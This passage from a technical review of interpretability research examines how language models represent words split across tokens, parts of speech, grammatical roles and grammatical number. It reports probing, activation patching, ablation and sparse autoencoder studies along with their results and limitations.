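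Even when a probe measures exactly the right concept, the model may not use that concept. Lee and colleagues want anyone who claims linearity to specify whether the claim is about decodability or use.

### Where the predictions differ

Several of these views are compatible. A model might represent words and grammar as directions that appear in a set order across its layers, and represent stories in some other way. Many published probes for all three might also measure the wrong thing. But the views lead to different predictions about particular experiments.

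| Point of disagreement | Shared code | Hierarchy | Difference in kind | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular word | A linear probe finds it | Decodable from the earliest layers | A linear probe finds it | Decodable, because the input contains it |
| Part of speech | One direction serves all nouns, including words the probe has never seen | Decodable after word identity and before sentence meaning | A direction is possible | Accuracy drops when word identity no longer helps |
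| Narrative schema | A direction, found in the same way as any other | Decodable deeper than grammar, though before the final layers | No single direction; the structure lies in bound roles or in change over the text | The probe detects topic, genre or stock phrases |
| Same schema in new wording | The probe still works | The probe works in deeper layers and fails in early ones | A probe on one activation fails; a method that follows the text may succeed | The probe fails |
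| Same words with roles swapped | Further directions tell the two apart | Distinguishable once the model has processed the syntax | Distinguishable only if role and participant are bound together | A probe that relies on vocabulary cannot tell them apart |
| Ablating the direction a probe found | The model's handling of that concept changes | Removing grammar harms larger meaning more than the reverse | Little effect on story structure | Often no effect, because the model need not use what is decodable |
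| Applying a method for words to stories | It carries over | It carries over at the right depth | It does not carry over | It needs new controls before anyone can tell |

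## How activations come to stand for whole words

A language model's input consists of tokens, and many words are split into several. Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model used in most studies of this question, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. It receives "Hawaii" as two tokens, but "hawaii" as four. If the model has a single item for such a word, it has to build that item itself. On all four views, words are nevertheless the easy case, because the input is taken to contain them already.

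Attention cannot reach later tokens, so a word's last token is the first position where the model has the whole word. Researchers therefore look for the word's representation there.

### Evidence for an inner lexicon

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) first tested whether activations distinguish words from nonsense. The researchers took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. Their probe labelled each activation as a word or nonword according to its four nearest neighbours in the training data. At the last token, it reached 89% accuracy in layer 13, compared with 50% for guessing.

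The probe might only have detected tokens that seldom occur together, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on the second-to-last token of longer words, where accuracy reached only 61%. This control doesn't fully rule out that explanation, because fewer of the word's tokens have appeared by that point, leaving fewer unusual combinations to detect.

Kaplan and colleagues next tested whether the activation identifies the particular word. They split words that normally form one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the activation of "ts" with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. Around layer 15, the closest match was the original word in more than 80% of cases. When a typo had caused the split, the figure was about 40%.

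Words that are normally split into several tokens have no input vector of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the activation of the word's last token into a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", in place of X. With activations from the best layers, between the fifth and the seventh, the model wrote out the original word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of words, no layer's activation produced the word. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon, a stock of words that extends beyond its token vocabulary but doesn't cover every word.

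They also turned these activations into new vocabulary entries, so that the model could read and write a word as one token instead of several. This needed a short training run for the new entries but no change to the rest of the model. On Arabic text, the expanded model predicted the next token with 53.2% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for the original. When the new entries started from the average of each word's pieces instead, accuracy fell to 21.1%. This is some of the best evidence for the inner lexicon, since the model could use its own activation for a word in place of the word, but not the average of the word's pieces.

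### How the pieces combine

Kaplan and colleagues describe two steps. First, in layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a word draws heavily on the pieces before it, much more than a one-token word draws on the word before it. In most later layers it draws on them less. In the second step, the MLPs add vectors that resemble the whole word, a few layers before the activation itself resembles it.

To test the second step, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, which came from about 5% of layers. The model's activations then matched the right word in 18% of cases instead of 85%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. This result is close to circular, because removing vectors that resemble "eating" will leave something that resembles "eating" less. In a more convincing test, they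 split the names of countries and had the model complete "The capital of … is". Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name, but only to 74% when they removed random ones.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located the steps more precisely with activation patching, which means recording an activation in one run of a model and inserting it into another to see what changes. They scored each split word by the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the activation of its last piece and that of the unsplit word. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way. Llama-2-7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or" (0.91), but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48).

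"Poor" and "error" share their last piece, "or", so any difference between the model's activations there must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter took the output of the second layer's attention module at "or" in the run for "poor" and inserted it into the run for "error". The resulting activation was much closer to the one for "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the swap closed 53% of the gap between runs with the wrong and right first piece. No other single component had a larger effect. The same swap between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed about 6% of the gap, so this effect of attention is largely specific to assembling words.

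Other pairs share their first piece, such as "folder" (from "fo" and "lder") and "food" (from "fo" and "od"). Swapping the attention output between these words closed only 1% of the gap, as expected if that output depends only on the first piece. Swapping the output of the second layer's MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier pieces to the last piece, and the MLP combines the two. In longer words the middle pieces pass this information along, and the model has mostly assembled even a six-piece word by the seventh layer.

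Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. The number of layers the steps took depended on how the model represents word order. They took one to five layers in models whose attention uses the distance between tokens, and five to ten in models that give each position its own learned marker.

These depths need not conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' peak around layer 15, because the two studies measured different things. A patch succeeds once an activation contains enough information for later layers to finish building the word's representation, whereas a match with the word's input vector requires that representation to be complete.

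Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving the word from a store, but Busigin and Pinter reject any discrete lookup, because the word's representation improved smoothly, with no threshold, as they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength. This argument seems weak, because scaling up a retrieved vector would also increase its effect gradually. The two accounts are also closer than they first appear, because Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several stored vectors may combine to form one word.

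Busigin and Pinter's method needs an unsplit version of each word for comparison, so they could not test rare words, technical terms and many names, which the tokenizer always splits. Assembling the pieces probably matters most for these words.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models quiz questions split into single letters, without spaces. They counted a word as recovered if it was among the five vocabulary items closest to the activation at any letter. In each model's best layer, the share of words recovered ranged from 51% to 97%. Removing the recovered words' directions from the early layers onwards lowered the models' scores substantially, while removing them only from later layers made little difference. The models therefore seem to use the assembled words mainly in the early layers.

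The share of words a model recovers doesn't fully explain how much its quiz scores drop. The Qwen model recovered the fewest words, 51% to 55%, but lost only 2 to 9 points on the quizzes, while the Llama model recovered 56% to 71% and lost more than 30.

### What happens to the pieces

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that the activation at a word's last piece is not just a list of the pieces, which would also let the model write out the word in the repetition test. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single activation. At the last piece of a word or name, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. At the end of "Star Wars", for example, both "Star" and "Wars" became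 hard to decode. Feucht and colleagues call this drop token erasure, and they did not find it at other tokens.

They then tried to use erasure to list the items in a model's lexicon. For a sequence of n tokens ending at position q, their erasure score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here t runs over the positions in the sequence, and i is −1 or −2. The term δ(t, i) is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token at position t + i. The sign s is +1 if that token belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. A sequence scores highly if its own tokens become hard to decode but the tokens before it do not.

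Erasure is clear on average, but the score is an unreliable way to detect individual words. Applied to 500 Wikipedia articles, it extracted about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 44.9% were words or names, and the score found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Some of the other sequences were plausible units, such as "gold medalists", but there is no correct list to check them against.

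"Erasure" is also a misleading name. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under mild assumptions, two different prompts almost never give a transformer the same final activation at their last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. The pieces of a word must therefore still be recoverable in principle, even though a linear probe can no longer find them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly explains that the activations determine a single correct input, and that the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently.

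### Two routes for copying

Models also seem to have separate mechanisms for copying tokens and for copying words. An attention module contains many heads that gather information independently. Earlier work identified induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its previous occurrence and copying the token that came next. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once.

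Feucht and colleagues used prompts containing random tokens followed by a multi-token word or name, such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), then the start of the same sequence again. They recorded each head's output just before the second "w" and inserted it into a run whose first half no longer contained the word. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head had carried information about more than the next token. Heads that did this, which they call concept induction heads, mostly attend to the end of a word, where the evidence on assembly suggests the whole word is represented. When random tokens replaced the word, the largest effects were at most a third as large. Token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, attend to the next token to be copied and are mostly different heads.

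Ablating the concept heads in Llama-2-7B made the model worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it still copied text exactly. When the token heads were ablated instead, it could no longer copy nonsense, though it could still translate. Still without its token heads, and given a prompt that in effect called for copying a sentence containing "my comments to his lines", it wrote "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest, keeping the meaning. Two other models behaved similarly, but ablating token heads in a fourth, Pythia, gave less clear results.

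The concept heads' output also seems independent of language. Feucht and colleagues recorded it while the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

A follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* by Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), used the same heads to separate the contents of one activation. Each head multiplies what it reads by a matrix V and what it writes by a matrix O. Adding up the products for the top 80 concept heads gives a "concept lens":

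L = Σ OV

Multiplying an activation by the lens L keeps mainly what those heads would copy. The researchers tested whether Athens − Greece + China gives a vector closest to Beijing. On capital-city analogies like this one, accuracy was 47% with raw activations and 80% with the lens. A lens built from token heads worked better for changes of form, such as turning "code" into "coding". Raw activations can therefore give poor results even when the relation is present, because other information about the word obscures it.

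### Spelling, word and meaning

"The probe found the word" can thus mean at least three things:

| What a probe may find | Example: "bats" | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | The tokens or letters that make up "bats" | The probe also works on nonsense strings |
| Dictionary word | "bat", whether singular or plural | The result is the same for "bat" and "bats" |
| Meaning in context | The animals, in a sentence about caves | The result changes in a sentence about baseball, and survives translation |

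Most of the studies above don't separate all three. In Kaplan and colleagues' match with input vectors, "cat" and "cats" are different answers, so the match identifies a particular form of a word rather than its pieces or its dictionary entry. The copying experiments separate spelling from meaning, but they mostly use lists of isolated words, so they can't show whether the concept heads carry a word's usual meaning or its meaning in a particular sentence.

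In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and tested whether they produced the word "moon". Because the description left the word out, the models could not rely on its spelling. Llama-3-70B gave the exact word 79.5% of the time after one worked example and 89.5% after 24. The similarities between its activations for different concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for standard word vectors. The activations come from the point where the model is about to write the answer, so they may partly reflect the coming token, although the model had to infer that token from the description.

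### Words for perceptible and abstract things

A word's meaning might also affect how a model represents it. People process concrete words differently from abstract ones. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this distinction also affects how similar model representations are to human ones. Forty German speakers picked the odd one out from sets of three nouns. Together they covered all 9,880 possible sets from 40 nouns, and their choices gave a measure of how similar people consider each pair. The researchers then computed the similarity of the same pairs from the word vectors of five models.

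The correlation between human and model similarities ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an older model that produces only word vectors. Iaia and colleagues then used regression to remove the part of each vector that concreteness ratings could predict, and the correlations fell by 20.6% on average. Removing word frequency, length or spelling similarity never reduced them by more than 7.6%.

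The choice of nouns probably enlarged this effect. Iaia and colleagues drew them from the group of words with the widest range of concreteness and included very concrete and very abstract ones, while keeping other differences in meaning small. They used only the vectors that enter the model, before any layer has processed them, and averaged the vectors for the pieces of split words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that such averages ignore word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. The study by Iaia and colleagues shows that word vectors encode concreteness, but it can't show how a model handles concrete and abstract words in a sentence.

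Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied words in context in 23 models. For each of 40 concepts, ranging from concrete to abstract, they collected 100 Wikipedia passages and recorded the word's activation in each. They then computed which passages gave similar activations and compared these patterns between models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at matching depths. Uses of a word that have similar activations in one model thus tend to have similar activations in others.

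Their result on concreteness comes from a separate experiment with about 1,000 words. Each word w appeared in a neutral prompt, τ₀, and in five others, τ, which directed attention to such things as its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The shift caused by a prompt is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r is the word's activation. If context simply added a fixed vector, φ would be the same for every word. It was far from that, since the most important single direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. Concrete words shifted in directions closer to the average for the prompt, and abstract words deviated more. The correlation between concreteness and deviation ranged from −0.21 to −0.41 across four models and three depths.

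Hu and colleagues interpret this as greater flexibility in abstract words, which lack a firm basis in perception. The correlations are consistent but modest, and they are based on how much a word departs from other words under the same prompt, which is not quite the same as how much its own meaning varies. Concreteness had no consistent relation to the size of the shift. Together, the two studies suggest that concrete and abstract words differ in degree, and neither gives a reason to think that models store them differently.

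### Why words are an easy test

Finding words in a model's activations reveals little beyond the input, because a one-token word is already there as a single token. When a word is split into several tokens, the model has to combine them, but the tokens and their order still determine which word it is.

Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem also holds for a network with random weights, so in principle one can recover every word of a prompt from a model that has learned nothing. Sometimes a simple method is enough. Hewitt and Liang's figures imply that a linear probe could learn arbitrary tags for individual words with 75.7% accuracy on their untrained network, slightly better than on ELMo's trained first layer. Success at identifying words can therefore show that a probe works, but not that it can detect something a model has inferred.

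Words are also unusually easy to check. Busigin and Pinter could compare each split word with the same word as a single token, though they had to leave out words with no single-token form. The more informative results at this level come from tests where the answer isn't in the input, such as producing "moon" from a description, or "child" in a language other than those of the original word and its translation.

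## Whether a part of speech can be separated from the words that carry it

Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that labels "banana" as a noun may only have detected the word "banana". Control tasks measure how easily a probe can rely on word identity, but they don't show how a model combines a word with its part of speech in a single activation.

A model could represent "walk" as a verb most simply by adding two vectors, one for "walk" and one shared by all verbs. Alternatively, the representation could include something specific to "walk" as a verb that neither vector supplies. Linguists have a similar disagreement about which expressions people store whole and which they build from parts. Few dispute that speakers must store idioms, whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts. Usage-based theories, which Houghton and colleagues associate with the linguists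 Joan Bybee and Adele Goldberg, hold that speakers also store frequent words and phrases whose properties are completely predictable.

### Splitting an activation into word, class and interaction

Houghton and colleagues studied words that occur as both nouns and verbs. For each word i and class c, they averaged the activations of all its occurrences at a given layer. They then split this average, M(i, c), into four parts:

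M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the average over all words and both classes. The word effect α(i) is the difference between word i's average and μ. The class effect β(c) is the difference between the average for class c, noun or verb, and μ. The interaction γ(i, c) is the remainder, such as what is particular to "walk" as a verb after we account for "walk" in general and verbs in general.

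Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but one number is enough to show the arithmetic:

| | Noun | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| plan | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The overall average μ is 4. "Walk" averages 6, so its word effect is +2, and "plan" averages 2, so its word effect is −2. Nouns average 2 and verbs average 6, so the class effects are −2 and +2. If activations were plain sums of these effects, "walk" as a verb would have the value 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Its value is 9, so the interaction is +1. The same calculation gives −1 for "walk" as a noun, +1 for "plan" as a noun and −1 for "plan" as a verb. Changing from noun to verb adds 6 to "walk" and 2 to "plan". The class effects account for the average change of 4, and the interactions for each word's departure from that average.

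To compare the sizes of these effects, Houghton and colleagues square them and add up the squares for each kind. Over the four cells of the example, the word effects come to 16, the class effects to 16 and the interactions to 4, or 44%, 44% and 11% of the total.

The example also shows how word identity can interfere with a probe for part of speech. "Walk" as a noun and "plan" as a verb both have the value 3, so no probe could tell from this number alone which is the noun. When a representation has more numbers, word and class can vary along different directions, and a probe can then identify the class regardless of the word.

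The interaction is a remainder, so it also includes any error in the averages. To deal with this, Houghton and colleagues split each word's occurrences into two halves and estimated every effect in both. A real interaction should look the same in each half. The random errors in the two halves are unrelated, so multiplying the two estimates cancels them out. On simulated activations with no interaction, the method falsely detected one in about 5% of cases, which is the error rate it allows.

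### Results from six models

The sentences came from six collections of English text with grammatical labels, containing 706,323 words in total. Seventy-eight word forms occurred at least ten times each as a noun and as a verb. "Walk" and "walking" counted as separate words. They enter the model as different tokens, so pooling them could have made a difference between tokens look like a difference between parts of speech. The researchers also compared subjects with objects, using 49 nouns that occurred often enough as both.

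They tested three OPT-BabyLM models, trained on a 100-million-word collection of language available to children, and three Pythia models, trained on about a hundred times as many tokens. The largest model in each family has 1.3 or 1.4 billion parameters. At the final layer, the shares were as follows:

| Comparison | Models | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | OPT-BabyLM | 81–84% | 5–7% | 10–13% |
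| Noun and verb | Pythia | 66–69% | 8–10% | 24–25% |
| Subject and object | OPT-BabyLM | 89–90% | 4–5% | 5–7% |
| Subject and object | Pythia | 83–84% | 7–8% | 9% |

In all six models, the interaction between word and part of speech is larger than the shared effect of part of speech, and in Pythia it is more than twice as large. The average difference between nouns and verbs therefore leaves out most of what changes when a particular word moves from one class to the other. For grammatical role, the two effects are about the same size, and Houghton and colleagues suggest that part of speech may be more closely tied to individual words than grammatical role is. A usage-based theory would predict the larger interactions in Pythia, since a model that has processed more text has had more chances to learn about particular combinations. But the two model families also differ in their design and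 in the kind of text they learned from.

These percentages cover only the variation that word and class together account for. Most of the total variation, 56% to 72%, comes from the particular context in which a word occurs. The word itself contributes 19% to 38%, the interaction between word and class 2% to 8%, and class only 1% to 3%.

A class with a small share can still be easy to decode. A linear probe uses only one direction, so its accuracy depends on how far apart nouns and verbs lie along that direction relative to the spread within each group. Word identity also causes almost no interference along the class direction. Removing that direction would leave more than 99% of the word effect intact, so in this sense the models do represent part of speech separately from the words that carry it.

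The interaction, by contrast, partly overlaps with the word and class effects. In the noun–verb comparison, 11% to 24% of it lies within the directions those effects occupy, compared with about 2% to 6% for random directions. The interaction is nearly absent before the first layer (less than 1%), as expected, and grows with depth.

### Reading the class from the interaction alone

Houghton and colleagues next tested whether the interaction contains information about part of speech. They removed the direction in which nouns and verbs differ on average, then trained a separate linear probe for each word to tell, for example, the noun uses of "walk" from its verb uses. Each probe's examples all used the same word, so the word's identity could not help. The probes averaged 0.94 accuracy at the final layer of the largest Pythia model and 0.90 in the largest OPT-BabyLM model, where chance is 0.50.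 Probes for subject and object reached 0.84 and 0.80. When the researchers shuffled the labels within each word, accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

The accuracy of 0.94 depends on training a new probe for each word. Once the shared direction is removed, the average noun and the average verb are identical, so a single linear probe for all 78 words could not tell nouns from verbs. The noun "walk" still differs from the verb "walk", but in a way that is not common to words in general and that a general-purpose part-of-speech probe could not use.

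The preceding context might explain the result. "The" often comes before the noun "walk" and "to" before the verb, while other words may typically follow different ones. To test this, Houghton and colleagues trained a linear map to predict a token's activation from the preceding token's activation, using only words outside their list. On the 78 listed words, the map reproduced 11% to 21% of the interaction at the final layer. A more flexible network changed this share by at most three percentage points. Most of the interaction therefore seems to arise when the model processes the word together with its context.

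The control does not rule out differences in meaning. For example, "to book a room" is further in meaning from "a book" than "to walk" is from "a walk". An interaction between word and class would include such differences, and the decomposition cannot separate them from grammar. The sample is also unusual, because most nouns never occur as verbs, so the method can't be applied to them.

### An interaction that nobody planted

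Even in a perfectly regular language, a network can develop an interaction. Houghton and colleagues showed this with an artificial language of 60 words, four classes and 400 contexts. Every word occurred 24 times in each class, each time in a different context. The probabilities for the next token followed the formula

P(next token) = softmax(s[w₁·word + w₂·class + w₃·interaction + w₄·context])

The constant s controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most likely tokens, and the four weights set the strength of each effect. When w₃ is zero, a combination has no effect beyond the separate effects of its word, its class and its context. The researchers trained small networks with one hidden layer to predict these probabilities, then decomposed the hidden layer in the same way as the language models' activations.

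Networks with a linear hidden layer never developed an interaction on their own, but those with ReLU often did. In the widest ReLU networks, the method detected an interaction in 45% of runs with no planted interaction, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

To see why, suppose a hidden unit receives 1 for "walk" and 0 for "plan", plus 1 for a verb and −1 for a noun. The sum is 2 for "walk" as a verb and 0 for "walk" as a noun, and 1 and −1 for "plan", so the gap between verb and noun is 2 for both words. ReLU then turns the −1 into 0, which shrinks the gap for "plan" to 1 and leaves the gap for "walk" at 2. The gap now depends on the word, so the output contains an interaction between word and part of speech even though the input was a plain sum.

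Language models contain similar nonlinear steps, so some of their interaction probably comes from how they compute rather than from irregularities in English. The experiment can't show how much. The unplanted interaction was tiny, with a median share of about 0.6% in the widest networks, but a transformer has many more nonlinear steps than a network with one hidden layer, and English does have irregularities. An interaction alone is therefore not enough to show that a model has stored the verb "walk" as a separate item.

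### Words multiplied by roles

A plain sum also leaves out who does what in a sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, develop Smolensky's remedy of multiplying each word by its role before adding. The technical name is a tensor product representation. The word is the filler, with a vector f, and its place in the sentence is the role, with a vector r. "The actor will see the chef" becomes

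E = f(actor) ⊗ r(subject) + f(see) ⊗ r(verb) + f(chef) ⊗ r(object)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first vector by every number in the second and arranging the results in a table. Suppose the vector for "actor" is (1, 2), "chef" is (3, 1), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "the actor sees the chef" becomes actor ⊗ subject + chef ⊗ object, a table with (1, 2) in its first column and (3, 1) in its second. For "the chef sees the actor", the columns swap. Adding the word vectors without roles gives (4, 3) for both sentences.

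The model's activation doesn't have to look like this table. Zhang and McCoy assume only that it is a linear function of the table's entries, written out as one long list vec(E):

h = W vec(E) + b

Linear probes follow from this assumption. To find the subject, one needs a vector u that gives 1 when multiplied with the subject's role vector and 0 when multiplied with any other role vector. Such a vector exists as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. The probe then takes three steps:

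1. Recover the table from the activation, vec(E) ≈ W⁺(h − b), where W⁺ approximately reverses W.
2. Multiply the table by u. The verb and the object drop out because their roles give 0, which leaves f(actor).
3. Multiply the result with the vector of every candidate word. The word with the highest score is the predicted subject.

Every step is linear, so the three steps can be combined into one matrix and one list of constants. The result has the same form as an ordinary linear probe but requires no separate training. Replacing u with the corresponding vector for the object gives an object probe that uses the same word vectors.

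SAE features follow in almost the same way. The strength of a feature for "actor as subject" would be

z = ReLU(f(actor)ᵀ E u)

where f(actor)ᵀEu measures how closely the sentence's subject matches "actor". An SAE built like this has one feature for each pair of word and role. An ordinary SAE would list "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as two unrelated features, whereas on this account they share a factor.

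Zhang and McCoy tested the theory on 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", made from 77 occupations and five verbs. They took the activation at the full stop from three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and sentence vectors from three models designed to produce them. With learned word and role vectors, their formula explained 64% to 74% of the variation in the language models' activations and at least 90% of the variation in the sentence vectors.

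In the language model Qwen3-8B, the probe derived from the formula identified the subject with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for a trained probe. For the object, the figures were 98.3% and 99.9%. The largest reported gap among the sentence probes was for subjects in the sentence model ModernBERT, where the derived probe reached 89.6% and the trained one 99.3%. The derived SAE features separated sentences with and without the relevant pair about as well as features from ordinary SAEs, or better. That comparison somewhat favours the formula, since the ordinary SAEs had to learn the pairs.

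The formula also predicted the results of activation patching. In one experiment, a model read that an actor would see a student and then had to complete "the student will be seen by the". Ordinary patching inserts an activation from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor". Instead, Zhang and McCoy calculated the difference between the two prompts from their word and role vectors. The effects of the two methods correlated above 0.999 across layers and tokens in all three language models.

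### A regular rule that produces interactions

The product formula could also explain the interaction between "walk" and "verb". Zhang and McCoy's roles are subject, verb and object, but we can also treat the classes noun and verb as roles. In the one-number example, suppose "walk" has the value 3 and "plan" the value 1, while "noun" has the value 1 and "verb" the value 3. Multiplying word by class gives 3, 9, 1 and 3, the four entries in the table. A model that worked like this would store nothing about "walk" as a verb, but the decomposition would still show an interaction.

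This holds in general. Write each word's vector as the average word vector plus a difference, f = f̄ + d, and each role's vector as the average role vector plus a difference, r = r̄ + e. Their product is then

f ⊗ r = f̄ ⊗ r̄ + d ⊗ r̄ + f̄ ⊗ e + d ⊗ e

In order, the terms are the overall average, the word effect, the class effect and the interaction. For "walk" as a verb, both averages are 2 and both differences are 1, so the terms are 4, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 9.

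A large interaction is therefore compatible with a completely regular rule. To distinguish such a rule from word-by-word storage, a researcher could learn the class vectors from some words, then use them with a new word's own vector to predict its interaction. This will work if the rule is right, but should fail if the model stores each combination separately. Neither study has tried this.

The product formula has to be tested on new combinations because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. With long enough vectors, the one for "walk" could contain its noun activation and its verb activation side by side, and the role vector would select one of them. A good fit to combinations from the training data would then be weak evidence that the word and its part of speech are separable. Zhang and McCoy did test new combinations for grammatical role. They withheld seven occupations from the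 subject position and seven others from the object position, then predicted the activations of sentences that used them in those positions. In the three sentence models, the formula explained 95% of the variation, compared with 97% for familiar combinations.

This is good evidence that these models combine words and grammatical roles by a general rule, at least in sentences with one fixed structure. It is weaker evidence about parts of speech, because no word in the test sentences serves as both a noun and a verb, and the researchers chose the roles in advance. They also did not report the test of new combinations for the language models, where the formula had already fitted less well.

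### How plural passes from noun to verb

Grammatical information can also move away from the word that carries it. In "the men in the park are", the verb has to agree with "men", which is four tokens earlier. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced how this information moves through Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. They trained SAEs on its components, looked for features whose strength differed between singular and plural sentences, and altered those features to see whether the predicted verb changed.

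The vector the model looks up for "men" already contains features for plural nouns. Attention carries this information to the last token, either directly or through the token just after the noun. There, further features make plural verbs such as "are" and "have" more likely. Plural nouns also suppress a feature that otherwise makes singular verbs more likely, and this suppression has a larger effect than directly making plural verbs more likely.

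The model seems to treat singular as the default and mark only the plural. Nearly all the relevant noun features were strong for plurals and weak for singulars. In sentences such as "the men that the dog sees", setting the most influential one to its singular value moved the choice of verb 64% of the way from plural to singular. Making the opposite change to singular nouns moved it only 21% of the way towards plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found mostly plural features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, however, adding the plural in the same type of sentence had a larger effect (69%) than removing it (46%).

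Pythia has several plural features that respond to different kinds of noun. One responds most strongly to groups of people, such as "workers" and "citizens", another to concrete objects, such as "lamps" and "bottles", and a third to words connected with art, learning and religion. This resembles the interaction between word and part of speech, because the model's marker for a grammatical category depends partly on the noun's meaning. The division could also be a product of the method, since Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some features that belong together. In each of the larger models, a single plural feature had the largest effect in every type of sentence they tested.

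Grammar is most clearly separate from words at the tokens between a noun and its verb. In a long phrase like "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", the plural information from "birds" spreads to every token of the clause that follows, including "that" and "in", which have no number. This can cause mistakes. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the plural information from "lawyers" interferes. Removing this plural feature at the last token made the model favour singular verbs more.

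English number is an easier case than the difference between noun and verb, because "man" and "men" are different tokens, so the input usually shows whether a noun is singular or plural. The model also transfers this information to another token, and Solinsky and Pakhomov could not explain how attention finds the right noun. When they removed features from the vectors that control one important attention head, 11.0% of the removals disrupted the transfer, compared with 11.6% when they removed random directions.

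### The same grammar in other languages

One feature in Pythia that promotes plural verbs also raises the probability of "sont" in French and "são" in Portuguese, which both mean "are". Comparing languages helps show whether a feature responds to one particular word, because a feature that responds to plurals in both English and Turkish can hardly be doing so.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, made such comparisons in 23 languages. They used Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for all 23. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a linear probe on activations from the middle layer. They identified the 32 SAE features that most influenced each probe. For a given concept, up to half of these features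 were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

Ablating the features shared by at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%, which is close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%, so a fairly small set of features accounts for most of the drop. This is evidence about the probes, though, because Brinkmann and colleagues had chosen the features for their influence on the probes.

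Their translation experiment is more informative, since it changed what the model wrote. The researchers had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they held a single feature at an artificial value. This often changed whichever of tense, number or gender the feature represented, and seldom affected the other two. But changing a single feature did not work well for some concepts, the researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's writing.

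The grammatical concepts also partly overlap with one another. On average, two concepts shared 13.9% of their multilingual features, but singular and masculine shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words that express both at once, such as the French pronoun "il". If so, even features that work across languages partly reflect how individual words combine grammatical concepts.

SAEs are a somewhat shaky basis for these conclusions. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, point to earlier findings that SAEs extract interpretable features even from untrained models, and that they learn different features from one training run to the next. Solinsky and Pakhomov likewise found that SAEs could reconstruct an untrained Pythia about as well as the trained one. Boguraev and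 colleagues therefore searched for a single direction directly. Let b be the activation in "The man near the cabinet" and s the activation at the same place in "The men near the cabinet". For a direction a of length 1, they replaced b with

b + ((s − b)·a)a

which changes b only along a. They adjusted a until this change made the model choose "are" instead of "is", and then applied the same direction to sentences in other languages.

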